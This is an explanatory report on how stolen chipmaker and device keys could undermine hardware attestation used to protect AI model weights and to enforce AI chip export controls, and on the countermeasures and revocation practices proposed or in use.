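A rough calculation shows how little time the developer would have to react. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

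$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 800$ seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second the copy would take more than two hours, and at 100 gigabits per second it would take 80 seconds. These figures assume that the thief has the whole connection to himself and that nothing else slows him down.

A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the data key to decrypt them. Monitoring for large transfers might detect a terabyte of weights being copied out, but it wouldn't detect the key, which is typically 32 bytes long and arrives in a message that looks like any other reply from the broker. The developer could miss the theft unless it noticed something odd about the request.

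Revoking a key takes much longer than copying the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, the copying takes less than 15 minutes, so even an hour's delay in revocation would give an attacker enough time. Intel took a month to stop trusting the SGAxe key.

### Why revocation can't recall the weights

Revocation affects only future reports, and a thief with readable weights no longer needs to send any. He can run the model on hardware with no enclave and give copies to others. The developer can't suspend his account or monitor his use, because he isn't using the developer's service.

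If the developer encrypts the weights again with a new key, the old key still decrypts any copy stolen before the change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may steal encrypted weights and store them until they find a way to decrypt them. A chipmaker key stolen years later could let them do that if the broker still held the old data key and would still release it. A developer should therefore delete old keys as well as replace them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same broker key, since anyone who obtained that key could decrypt them all.

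A key that opened only the old model's weights would not expose a new model, and the stolen model may lose some of its value as better ones appear. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to weights can reveal some of the technical innovations behind them, which a competitor could use in its own models.

Prompts differ from weights in that users keep sending new ones. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that aims to hide prompts and answers from both the cloud company and Cohere, the AI company that runs the service. A thief who forged an attestation report for such a service would see only what users sent after being redirected.

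Every server running a model needs its weights, so the first wrongful release gives the thief all of them. Revocation after that can protect only the developer's other models. Leaked prompts can't be recovered either, and the harm could be severe for a hospital that sends patient records. But that loss grows with the number of users the thief redirects and the time he has, so quick revocation can prevent most of it.

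### How much the other layers help

Developers can protect weights with more than attestation. OpenAI's 2024 proposal listed trusted hardware as one of six measures, along with isolated networks and tighter physical security in data centres. OpenAI wrote that these measures must work together because any of them may fail. Many of the most capable models also stay in data centres that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that developers can keep weights together on secured servers, unlike research ideas, which are spread across documents and people's heads.

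An outsider with a stolen Intel device key would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key broker. If the developer guards both well, the outsider would have to break into its systems before the key was useful, and an intruder who got that far might find easier ways to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key broker and, for especially risky models, keeping it offline except when a server needs a key. These measures would give a forger fewer opportunities.

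The other layers of protection are weaker when the attacker works for the company that hosts the model, because the host already controls the storage, the network and the building. Developers use attestation mainly to protect the weights from the host, but a host with a stolen device key could defeat that protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model also assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave. If the model runs on a customer's premises, little may protect the weights except the contract and any [stricter rules](#) the broker applies.

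Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a developer may store the encrypted weights with less security than the enclave needs, because nobody should be able to decrypt them without the key. That is reasonable while the broker can recognise a genuine enclave, but weaker storage also makes the encrypted weights easier to steal, which would help an attacker who had stolen a chipmaker's key.

A developer can also decide to keep some models out of certain places entirely. In its approach to security for sites in other countries, OpenAI says that some advanced models may pose risks that rule out certain deployment environments.

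## Chip licences, location checks and usage reports

A key broker lets a developer decide which machines may run its model, and governments would like similar control over AI chips. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, but once a chip is abroad, officials have few ways to learn where it is or what its owner does with it. To help enforce the rules, researchers and lawmakers have proposed chips that would run only with a licence, prove their location, or keep a signed record of their work.

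As of December 2026, only location checks are in regular use, through monitoring software from NVIDIA. Licences, built-in off-switches, and usage records complete enough to police an agreement are still proposals.

### A licence in the firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that works only while it has a licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and the number of clock cycles for which the chip may run. The paper's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

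When the chip starts, its firmware checks the regulator's signature and the identifier on the licence. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used, so the owner can't reuse a licence. The firmware then counts down the cycles and stops the chip at zero. The scheme is called offline licensing because the owner can fetch the licence on another computer, so the chip never has to be online.

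The regulator signs licences with one key, and the chipmaker signs the firmware with another. A thief with the regulator's key could sign a licence for any chip and any number of cycles, so a valid licence would no longer show that the regulator had approved the chip's use.

The firmware signing key is more powerful, because the firmware contains the regulator's public key. A thief who can sign firmware could substitute his own public key or leave out the licence check. A running chip would then no longer be evidence of a licence from anyone. Petrie adds that an attacker might not need to steal this key if he could get a chipmaker employee to introduce a back door.

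To protect the regulator's key, Petrie suggests requiring each licence to have signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. With three regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief would need two of their keys. But this would not help if someone stole the firmware signing key, because the firmware contains the rule about how many signatures a licence needs. Petrie would rather not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, since they may have a conflict of interest, but anyone with the chipmaker's firmware key could overrule the regulators.

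In 2021, NVIDIA limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Soon afterwards, it released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit from one model. Because the driver came from NVIDIA, nobody needed a stolen key to get around the limit.

The regulator might also want proof that a chip has installed the licensing firmware and can't return to an older version. Petrie proposes that the chip sign a statement of the oldest firmware version it will accept. The regulator could require signed proof that an owner had used his earlier licences before issuing more, which would make stockpiling harder. Both proofs depend on the device key. An owner with a copy of that key could claim that a chip had been updated when it was still running the old, unrestricted firmware.

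Petrie thought chips such as NVIDIA's H100 might support licensing within a year, because they already check firmware signatures and can reject old versions. NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no such control.

### An off-switch in the silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check out of the firmware and into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread among each chip's computing circuits. Each block would control an essential operation, such as routing data, and perform it only while the block had an allowance left.

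The allowance is zero when the power comes on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use. They sign a licence for that nonce and send it back. To disable the blocks by tampering with the hardware, an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like the H100.

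The manufacturer builds the authoriser's public key into the circuit, where firmware can't change it, so a thief with only the firmware signing key couldn't license a chip. The authoriser's private key never enters the chip, so taking the chip apart wouldn't reveal it. But a thief who stole that private key could sign unlimited licences, and a running chip would no longer be evidence that the authoriser had approved its use.

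The chipmaker can't change the public key in chips it has already made, which protects that key but makes a theft of the matching private key harder to repair. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. That would be a big improvement, but Petrie's design is meant to prevent unauthorised use on that scale.

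Mixing different kinds of block in one chip could help more. The main design uses ECDSA, a signature algorithm that a large quantum computer could break. Petrie suggests adding blocks that use other algorithms, including some designed to resist quantum computers, and blocks that compare secret numbers stored in advance. A thief with the ECDSA key would then satisfy only some of the blocks, and the rest would keep the chip from working properly. However, some of the alternatives need a secret that both the chip and the authoriser hold, so the authoriser would have to guard a database of those secrets, much as Intel guards the secrets behind its device keys.

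### Locating a chip by its reply time

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A server at a known place sends a nonce, and the chip signs it with its device key and returns it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so if the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the responder can be no further away than

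$d_{\max} = 200 \times \frac{t}{2} = 100t$ kilometres.

If the signal travels through fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the responder within about 1,000 kilometres. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would then show that the responder was not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A radio signal moves at nearly the full speed of light and could cover about 1,500 kilometres each way in the same time, which would still not reach mainland China.

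The responder may be much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. So a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area, since the responder has to be within the limit for each server.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses whether such checks are practical and worth their cost. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay matters.

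The timing locates whatever signed the nonce. The regulator concludes that this was the chip because nothing else should have the chip's device key. If somebody has copied the key, another computer within the 1,000 kilometres could have signed the reply, and the chip could be anywhere. The distance calculation would still be correct for that computer, but it would no longer help locate the chip, even with more servers and better clocks.

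A list of the exported chips' public keys would protect the regulator, as it would a key broker, against a thief with the root key, but not against someone who has copied a listed chip's device key.

The published attacks described above extracted device keys from Intel and AMD processors, not NVIDIA GPUs. They are a reason for caution about location checks on GPUs, but they don't show that anyone has defeated such a check with an extracted key.

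### Signed records of what a chip did

Governments may also want to know what a chip has been doing. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival states could check that each was following agreed rules on large AI projects that use thousands of chips for months.

One of their proposals is for chips to sign workload certificates. A certificate might state that a chip had trained a particular model with particular code and data, or that a particular model had produced a particular text. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have already open-sourced a limited version. A version strong enough for a treaty would also have to show that no certificates were missing.

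In the fuller version, the owner declares what work the chips will do and where in memory the model and data will be. System software on the chips compares the declaration with what happens and signs a certificate of the result. Secure boot makes sure this software is present. The certificates therefore depend on both the device key and the firmware signing key.

An owner could use a copied device key to sign certificates for training that never took place, or use the firmware signing key to install software that made genuine chips sign false certificates about themselves. The signatures would be valid in both cases, but the certificates would no longer be evidence of what the chips had done.

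Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to notice missing certificates. One is to compare the computing time recorded in the certificates with the time the owner's chips had available. Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips continuously for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If its certificates cover only 6 million, it has to explain the other 1.2 million.

This check makes it harder to hide a project by withholding certificates. But an owner who could forge certificates could fill the gap with certificates for invented work, and the total would match the expected figure. The chip count would still be good evidence if inspectors had made it independently.

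Another proposal combines certificates with licences. Chips would slow down unless the other state regularly confirmed that their certificates complied with the agreement. Someone with a stolen device key could use it to sign a false certificate and get a genuine confirmation, without needing the key that signs the confirmations.

Forging records may not require stealing a key if the chip's designer is on one side of the agreement. China might not want to rely on certificates from American chips, because an American company could sign firmware that made false records for an American project. Baker and colleagues list this abuse of signing authority among the problems an agreement would have to solve. They think solving it requires a secure way to revoke keys, which they note is common in cryptographic systems. Revocation would work less well if the chip's owner benefited from the false records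 and could refuse to install the update.

The table shows what each key supports. "Proposed" means that no chipmaker is known to have put the full mechanism into use.

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Key | What stops being evidence if someone steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence checked by firmware | Proposed | Regulator's licensing key | A valid licence, as proof that the regulator approved the chip's use |
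| Licence checked by firmware | Proposed | Firmware signing key | A running chip, as proof that it has a licence at all |
| Off-switch in the silicon | Proposed | Authoriser's key | A running chip, as proof that the authoriser approved its use |
| Timed reply signed by the chip | Proposed as a legal requirement; NVIDIA uses a software location check | Device key | A fast reply, as proof that the chip is nearby |
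| Workload certificate | Proposed; a limited version exists | Device key | A certificate, as proof that this chip did the work |
| Workload certificate | Proposed; a limited version exists | Firmware signing key | A certificate, as proof that a genuine chip recorded its work truthfully |

### Stopping or spying on other people's chips

A thief could also use stolen keys against chip owners. Someone who has a GPU's firmware signing key and can install their own firmware can already disable the GPU or copy the data passing through it. Licensing adds another danger, because a chip that needs a licence stops working when none arrives. An attacker could shut down a data centre by destroying the licensing key or cutting off the supply of licences.

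If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorisation key, the chips would be permanently disabled, so Petrie's 2025 paper recommends encrypted backups in several places. Licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, operators could receive new licences by satellite or on a storage device that someone carries to them. In this design and the 2024 one, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so a brief power cut during a longer interruption in licensing could leave a data centre idle unless it had usable licences in reserve. The 2025 design makes reserves difficult because each licence answers a fresh nonce.

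Protecting a key against theft can conflict with protecting it against loss, because each backup is another copy that a thief could steal. Splitting the authority among three regulators and requiring all three signatures makes forgery harder, but losing one key then stops every chip. If any two of the three signatures are enough, an attacker must steal two keys to forge a licence or destroy two to stop the supply of licences.

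A thief who only copied the off-switch key couldn't use it to turn chips off, because a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. The 2024 design seems less safe in this respect, because its chips reject any licence whose number is not higher than the last one used. If a thief signed a licence with a very high number and got it onto someone else's chip, the chip would reject the regulator's next genuine licences. Designers could reduce this risk by limiting how much the number can rise at once.

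Even if the off-switch is built into the silicon, firmware might still carry the nonces and licences to and from the security blocks. An attacker with the firmware signing key could not unlock such a chip, but could presumably stop it with firmware that discards its licences.

Spying is also a concern. Petrie acknowledges that sending out the nonces requires about 10 kilobytes of data, which could worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet. Workload certificates could expose far more, because somebody has to examine the models and data behind them. Baker and colleagues suggest examining them inside enclaves, so that the checker learns only the result. A thief who could forge an enclave's attestation report might then receive the models, as he could from a key broker.

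NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues against building any remote off-switch into a chip. NVIDIA points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic systems use its GPUs. It calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure that the owner can't remove. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper Chip, and NVIDIA says the back door undermined users' confidence.

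Buyers have similar worries. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. NVIDIA denied that they did.

Advocates of chip controls accept some of this criticism. Petrie aims for an off-switch that nobody can use to block legitimate work, steal data or alter computations. The proposal to have several parties approve each licence would address part of NVIDIA's complaint about a single point of failure. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large AI projects, which would leave out hospital scanners.

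Baker and colleagues also describe a way for one state to see which of another state's chips have licences without being able to block those licences by withholding a signature. The state that owns the chips would set aside a few of them to approve licence requests, and the other state would monitor all communication with those few. An attacker might still sabotage the approving chips, so the researchers recommend keeping spares in highly secure places.

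NVIDIA's objection is strongest against a licence that depends on one regulator's key. It is weaker as a defence of present arrangements, because NVIDIA's firmware signing key is already a single point of failure for the GPUs that rely on it. Licensing would add to that risk, since a chip would stop working whenever its licence lapsed. A location check that only reports where a chip is would avoid this danger, because the chip would keep running if it lost contact with the service.

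### NVIDIA's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA's location check is part of Fleet Intelligence, a service the company introduced in 2025 to monitor the health and performance of GPUs in data centres. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the tracking as optional software, with no tracking hardware in the chip.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips when American export officials audit them. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

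Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of those in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million in 2023 alone. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

NVIDIA's technical introduction to the service describes an open-source program on the server that requests an attestation report from the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the report, daily or when the customer asks, to verify the GPU's identity and firmware. The program can read the server's state but doesn't change its settings, so as designed it can't turn a GPU off.

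If someone copied a GPU's device key, a passing attestation result would no longer prove that the response came from that GPU. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

The technical introduction doesn't explain how the service finds a GPU's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays. If the GPU signs the timed replies, the result depends on its device key. If only the server's software answers, the service has to trust the company that runs the server, whether or not anyone has stolen a key.

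The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections of data centres, statements from the companies holding the chips, and location signals from the chips. Only the location signals would need a key inside the chip.

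The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation.

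As of early December 2026 the bill was not law, but negotiators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The final text was expected in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (18 November 2026).

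Rehman quotes the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, but it would have to use techniques feasible on the day the Act became law. That wording would allow location software like NVIDIA's, but probably not an off-switch that chipmakers would need years to design into new chips.

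## Checks that do not rest on the chipmaker's signature

A forger with a stolen chipmaker key can produce signatures that verify just as the chip's own would, so examining the signature on an attestation report more closely doesn't help. The hospital has to look for other signs of forgery or ask for evidence from somebody other than the chipmaker.

### Signs of a forgery

Some forged reports contain values that a customer can recognize as wrong. AMD's device certificates name the product line, so a hospital that has rented a Turin server can reject a report from a Milan chip. It can also reject a firmware version that AMD hasn't released or, on an Intel server, a TDX module whose hash matches none of Intel's releases. These checks catch a careless forger, or one whose only stolen key came from the wrong kind of machine, but they miss a careful forger who copies the values from a genuine report.

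The same chip may also seem to be in two places. Many customers' virtual machines can share one processor, so a hundred reports with the same chip identifier may be normal. Reports with that identifier from two hosting companies on the same day are more suspicious. A single verifier could easily miss this, but a service that checks reports for many customers is more likely to notice.

A cloud company can look for the chip in its own inventory. The hospital can check that inventory only if the company publishes it or answers questions about it.

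Only the chipmaker knows for certain that it never issued a particular certificate. Intel's registration service checks a multi-processor server when the server registers, not each time it sends a report.

A verifier could look for forged chip certificates by requesting the chip's certificate from AMD's key server over a secure web connection and comparing its public key with the one in the certificate it was given. If a thief with AMD's root key had invented the chip, the server should have no certificate for it. If the thief had copied a real chip's identifier, AMD's certificate would contain a different public key.

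A verifier that uses the certificate supplied with the report never makes this comparison. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that Google's AMD machines keep cached copies of their certificates instead of requesting them from AMD, which is sensible only while the root key is safe.

None of these records reveals a copied device key, because the certificate that goes with it is real.

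### Lists of approved chips

A verifier can also reject any chip that isn't on an approved list. Google now publishes such a list for its TDX servers, which helps a verifier distinguish a machine in Google's data centre from one in a basement that produces the same report. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how the verifier looks up the PPID, an identifier that Intel includes in each device certificate, in Google's public registry. If the chip is there, the registry returns a short record with the server's location and the date Google last renewed its certificates.

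Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum and runs some of its services in TDX enclaves, has added the check to its verification library. The check requires one web request.

With the list, a forger needs a key from one of Google's own servers, which are in guarded buildings, rather than from a server he has bought. The list helps a lot against the physical attacks that prompted these designs. It would help less against an attack like SGAxe, which extracted a key with software alone, because an attacker might be able to run the software on a listed server remotely.

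The list gives little protection if someone steals Intel's root key. The record in Google's example contains no public key, so the verifier compares only identifiers, which are not secret. According to *Proof of Cloud*, every TDX virtual machine can read its processor's PPID. A thief could put a listed PPID in a forged certificate and pass the check.

A list of the chips' public keys would stop the attacker, but the owner would have to update the list whenever a firmware patch changed the device keys.

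Google also puts a hash of the virtual machine's project number, location and instance number into a field of the TDX report. This helps show that a genuine report belongs to a particular customer's machine. A thief with a device key can put the same hash in a forged report if he knows those three values, and a dishonest administrator at the cloud company probably would know them.

### Endorsements from the machine's owner

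Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a statement, signed by a server's owner, that a particular server belongs to it. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes how the owner prepares one:

1. The owner records the permanent identifier of every processor it buys.
2. When a server first starts, it generates an identifier for the whole machine, called the PIID. Unlike the processors' identifiers, the PIID can change if the owner resets the machine.
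3. A manifest signed by Intel connects the PIID with the processors inside. The owner compares those processors with its inventory and signs the endorsement.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for the endorsement and explains how to check it. After the usual attestation checks, the verifier compares the PIID in the attestation evidence with the one in the endorsement. If they match, the verifier learns the owner's name. The verifier must also separately obtain a trusted copy of the certificate behind the owner's signature.

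The main drawback is having to keep the inventory accurate. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps its PIID unless someone resets the server, so its endorsement still works. The same would be true of a server the owner sold without resetting. Whoever had the server could take their time extracting its device key, then use the key to impersonate a machine in the owner's data centre.

Resetting a server gives it a new PIID, but that would not necessarily stop a thief who had already copied the old device key. He could present the old certificate and endorsement together until one expired or somebody revoked a certificate he needed. Endorsements made with Intel's tool last five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, partly because their format has no way to cancel a single endorsement.

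Intel provides open-source tools for creating and checking Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). Benny_Intel wrote in a notice on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, that the first version of the signing tool could only extract identifiers, but Bronk and colleagues write in their July 2026 draft that the tool can also sign endorsements. Flashbots chose Google's registry because it was already available, but would prefer POE because any hosting company can adopt it.

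*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends the idea to other chipmakers. An organisation reads each chip's identifier from data the chipmaker has signed, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. The verifier performs normal attestation and checks that the identifiers match. The organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

TEE Anchor supports Intel's and AMD's enclaves and a forthcoming design from Arm. Sakurai tested the Arm design in an emulator because no production hardware was available. On Intel's TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, or 36 per cent of the time for ordinary verification. The prototype is open source, but Sakurai leaves operational deployment for future work.

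Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor works even if an attacker has stolen an attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificate connects the key to the chip it came from. This holds if the key came from a server the organisation hasn't endorsed, but not if the attacker has the chipmaker's root key, because he can then certify his own key under an endorsed chip's identifier.

A small change to TEE Anchor could fix this. The organisation's certificate already contains the device's public key, but only because the certificate format requires one, and the verifier ignores it. If the verifier compared this key with the one in the chipmaker's certificate, a thief with only the root key would fail. Sakurai chose identifiers instead so that organisations would not have to renew their certificates after each security update.

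The extra work may be manageable. Sakurai's prototype took about 7 milliseconds at most to issue a certificate, so most of the effort would go into collecting the new keys and distributing the certificates. Bronk and colleagues suggest renewing POEs when Intel updates its device certificates. An owner renewing a POE could also endorse the new public key, although the current POE format has no field for it.

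Some cloud companies sign their own evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how Microsoft's Azure certifies a key for each protected virtual machine under a Microsoft root. Because of that signature, Secret Network lets servers on Azure join without manual approval. Amazon's Nitro system relies on Amazon's signature alone. A stolen Intel or AMD attestation key could not be used to forge a Nitro report, but the customer still depends on a single company, Amazon, for the signature.

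### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group separate from the paper *Proof of Cloud*, maintains a shared database of verified machines for customers who do not trust the hosting company's own statement, or whose hosting company refuses to make one. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a public registry that matches chip identifiers with the buildings where the chips are. Several members check and sign each entry, and no member can change the registry alone.

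Several blockchain projects, including Secret Network, announced a joint effort when they responded to TEE.fail. Sakurai reports that adding a machine requires a majority vote. The evidence can include a visit by members or a radio tag that shows whether someone has tampered with the machine.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that verification by human witnesses was the only method in operation. Witnesses had to verify each processor separately, and the visits make this expensive. Users could submit attestation reports to a website for checking, but the public registry had no search interface.

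A witness can confirm that a server is in a certain building, which the chipmaker's signature can't show. But the verifier still uses the chip identifier to match later reports to that server. A thief with the server's device key would pass this check, and so would a thief with the root key who copied the identifier. Someone without either key would have to get a false entry past most of the members or replace the machine after the witness's visit.

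### A second chip in the same server

The paper *Proof of Cloud* proposes a different method, data center execution assurance (DCEA). It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records hashes of a computer's start-up software and can sign them. The TPM may be a separate chip or, on a rented virtual machine, software that the cloud company runs. The cloud company certifies the TPM's identity, so the verifier gets one signature that leads back to the chipmaker and another to the cloud company.

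For a server that a customer rents whole, the steps are:

1. When the server starts, Intel's measured-launch technology records hashes of the firmware, hypervisor and virtual TPM in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only if those hashes match the approved software.
3. The enclave puts a hash of the corresponding public key in its attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both the attestation report and a signed statement from the TPM. It checks the two certificate chains, the public key and the measurements that the two statements have in common.

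Unlike POE, this also gives the customer evidence about the hypervisor. If a dishonest administrator changed the hypervisor to spy on enclaves, the hashes would change and the TPM key would stop working.

The cloud company must give customers access to the TPM and support a measured launch, and not all cloud companies do. Getting a signed statement takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one, according to figures from the paper that Sakurai cites. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's enclaves currently lack the registers that DCEA uses to measure software after launch.

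*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that DCEA prevents an attacker from combining statements from two machines. The proof assumes that the chipmaker's keys are safe and that nobody can forge a hardware signature. A thief with a stolen device key could sign a report containing the hash of any TPM's public key and matching measurements. He would still need a TPM certified by the cloud company to sign the nonce, but he might get that signature by renting a server from the company.

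To close this gap, the cloud company could certify which processor is in the same server as each TPM. A device key from a server elsewhere would then fail the check. A thief with the root key could still copy the processor's identifier, unless the company also certified the processor's public key.

### How each check fares against two thefts

The table assumes that the thief has one stolen key and that the hosting company is honest about which machines it owns.

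| Check | One stolen device key | Stolen root key | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chip registry | Stops it unless the key came from a listed server | Fails if the thief copies a listed identifier | In use for TDX on Google Cloud |
| List of device public keys | Stops it unless the key is on the list | Stops invented certificates | A verifier or owner would have to build it and keep it current |
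| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Stops it unless the key came from an endorsed server | Fails if the thief copies an endorsed identifier | Intel's tools are available; the format is a draft |
| TEE Anchor | Stops it unless the key came from an endorsed server | Fails if the thief copies an endorsed identifier | Open-source prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Stops it unless the key came from a registered server | Fails if the thief copies a registered identifier | Early service, with human witnesses |
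| Data center execution assurance | May fail if the thief rents a server with a certified TPM | May fail in the same way | Prototype on Google Cloud |

Most of these checks greatly reduce the number of servers whose device keys are worth stealing, but only the list of public keys clearly stops a thief who has the root key.

A thief could also attack the second source of evidence by stealing the owner's signing key for POE or TEE Anchor. He could then endorse a server in his own workshop and use its device key to forge reports. The owner's key therefore needs much the same protection as a chipmaker's. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a workshop paper that shares its title with Flashbots' essay, points out that POE and DCEA depend on the hosting company's inventory and describe a machine only at one point in time.

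### When two signatures are independent

A second signature adds little if the thief who forged the first could forge it too. AMD certifies both the ordinary device key and the VLEK, the alternative signing key for cloud companies, so a thief with AMD's root key could presumably forge either certificate. Sakurai counts the VLEK as evidence of where a report came from, because its certificate identifies the cloud company. That is useful against someone who has extracted an ordinary device key from a server in his workshop.

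POE has a milder form of the problem. The owner's signature is independent of Intel, but the manifest that links the server to its processors still depends on Intel. Intel may sign the manifest and the device certificate with different keys, so a thief with one key might not be able to forge both, though an insider with wider access to Intel's signing systems might. The owner can reduce this risk by preparing the endorsement from a machine in its own building, where staff can see which processors they installed.

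The other designs also depend on how machines are enrolled. If an organisation added a machine to its list because of an attestation report received over the network, a forger could enrol a machine that doesn't exist, and the organisation would then sign the forger's claim. TEE Anchor avoids this only if the organisation reads the identifier from a machine under its control.

DCEA combines the chipmaker's signature with the cloud company's, but Intel's technology also measures the hypervisor before the TPM signs the measurements. A thief who could sign the Intel firmware involved might be able to falsify both the measurements and the attestation report. The TPM would still identify a server in the cloud company's fleet, but the software measurements it signs would no longer be reliable.

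A single government may also have power over both signers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers whether a government could compel a chipmaker to hand over keys and a cloud company to provide access to the traffic. The essay calls the part about the chipmaker speculative, but a customer who fears this would want the two companies to be under different governments.

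For some work, a customer can avoid relying on one chipmaker by running the same program on machines from several and comparing the results. If an attacker falsified the result on an Intel server, an uncompromised AMD server would give a different answer. But each additional server that receives the hospital's records is another place they could leak from. To limit that risk, the hospital would have to split the records so that no server held them in full, and computing on split data is much slower.

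Public logs could help reveal what somebody has signed with a chipmaker's key. The chipmaker would enter every certificate and firmware release in a log that anyone could read and nobody could alter undetected. Verifiers would have to refuse certificates that weren't in the log, so that a thief with the root key couldn't use a forged one without publishing it where the chipmaker could find it. The same applies to firmware, but the chip would have to refuse unlogged releases to stop them from running. A log of certificates wouldn't expose a copied device key, because the genuine certificate would already be there. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a similar public registry for TPM keys, so that verifiers could notice when two machines used the same one.

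## Revoking stolen keys and restoring trust

After a key is stolen, verifiers have to stop accepting it, and legitimate machines need another way to prove they are genuine. A single entry on a revocation list may be enough for one server's device key, but a stolen firmware signing key could force the chipmaker to replace chips that customers have already bought.

### One device key

Chuang and colleagues made TEE.fail public on 28 October 2025. Every false report from their public bot included the certificate of the server whose key they had taken, so any recipient could tell which certificate Intel needed to revoke.

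Intel added the key to its revocation list for multi-processor servers and told verifiers to make sure they had refreshed their copies after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the researchers went public. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's reports, but one with an older copy would accept them because the signatures and certificates were still valid.

Intel named one tool that still accepted the forgeries, the sample verification program that came with the bot. The program used an outdated saved copy of the list. Intel did not say how many customers' verifiers had the same problem.

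The revocation invalidated one key, but anyone with similar equipment could extract another from a different server. Blockchain networks therefore turned to controlling who could join. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already vetted its operators or started to.

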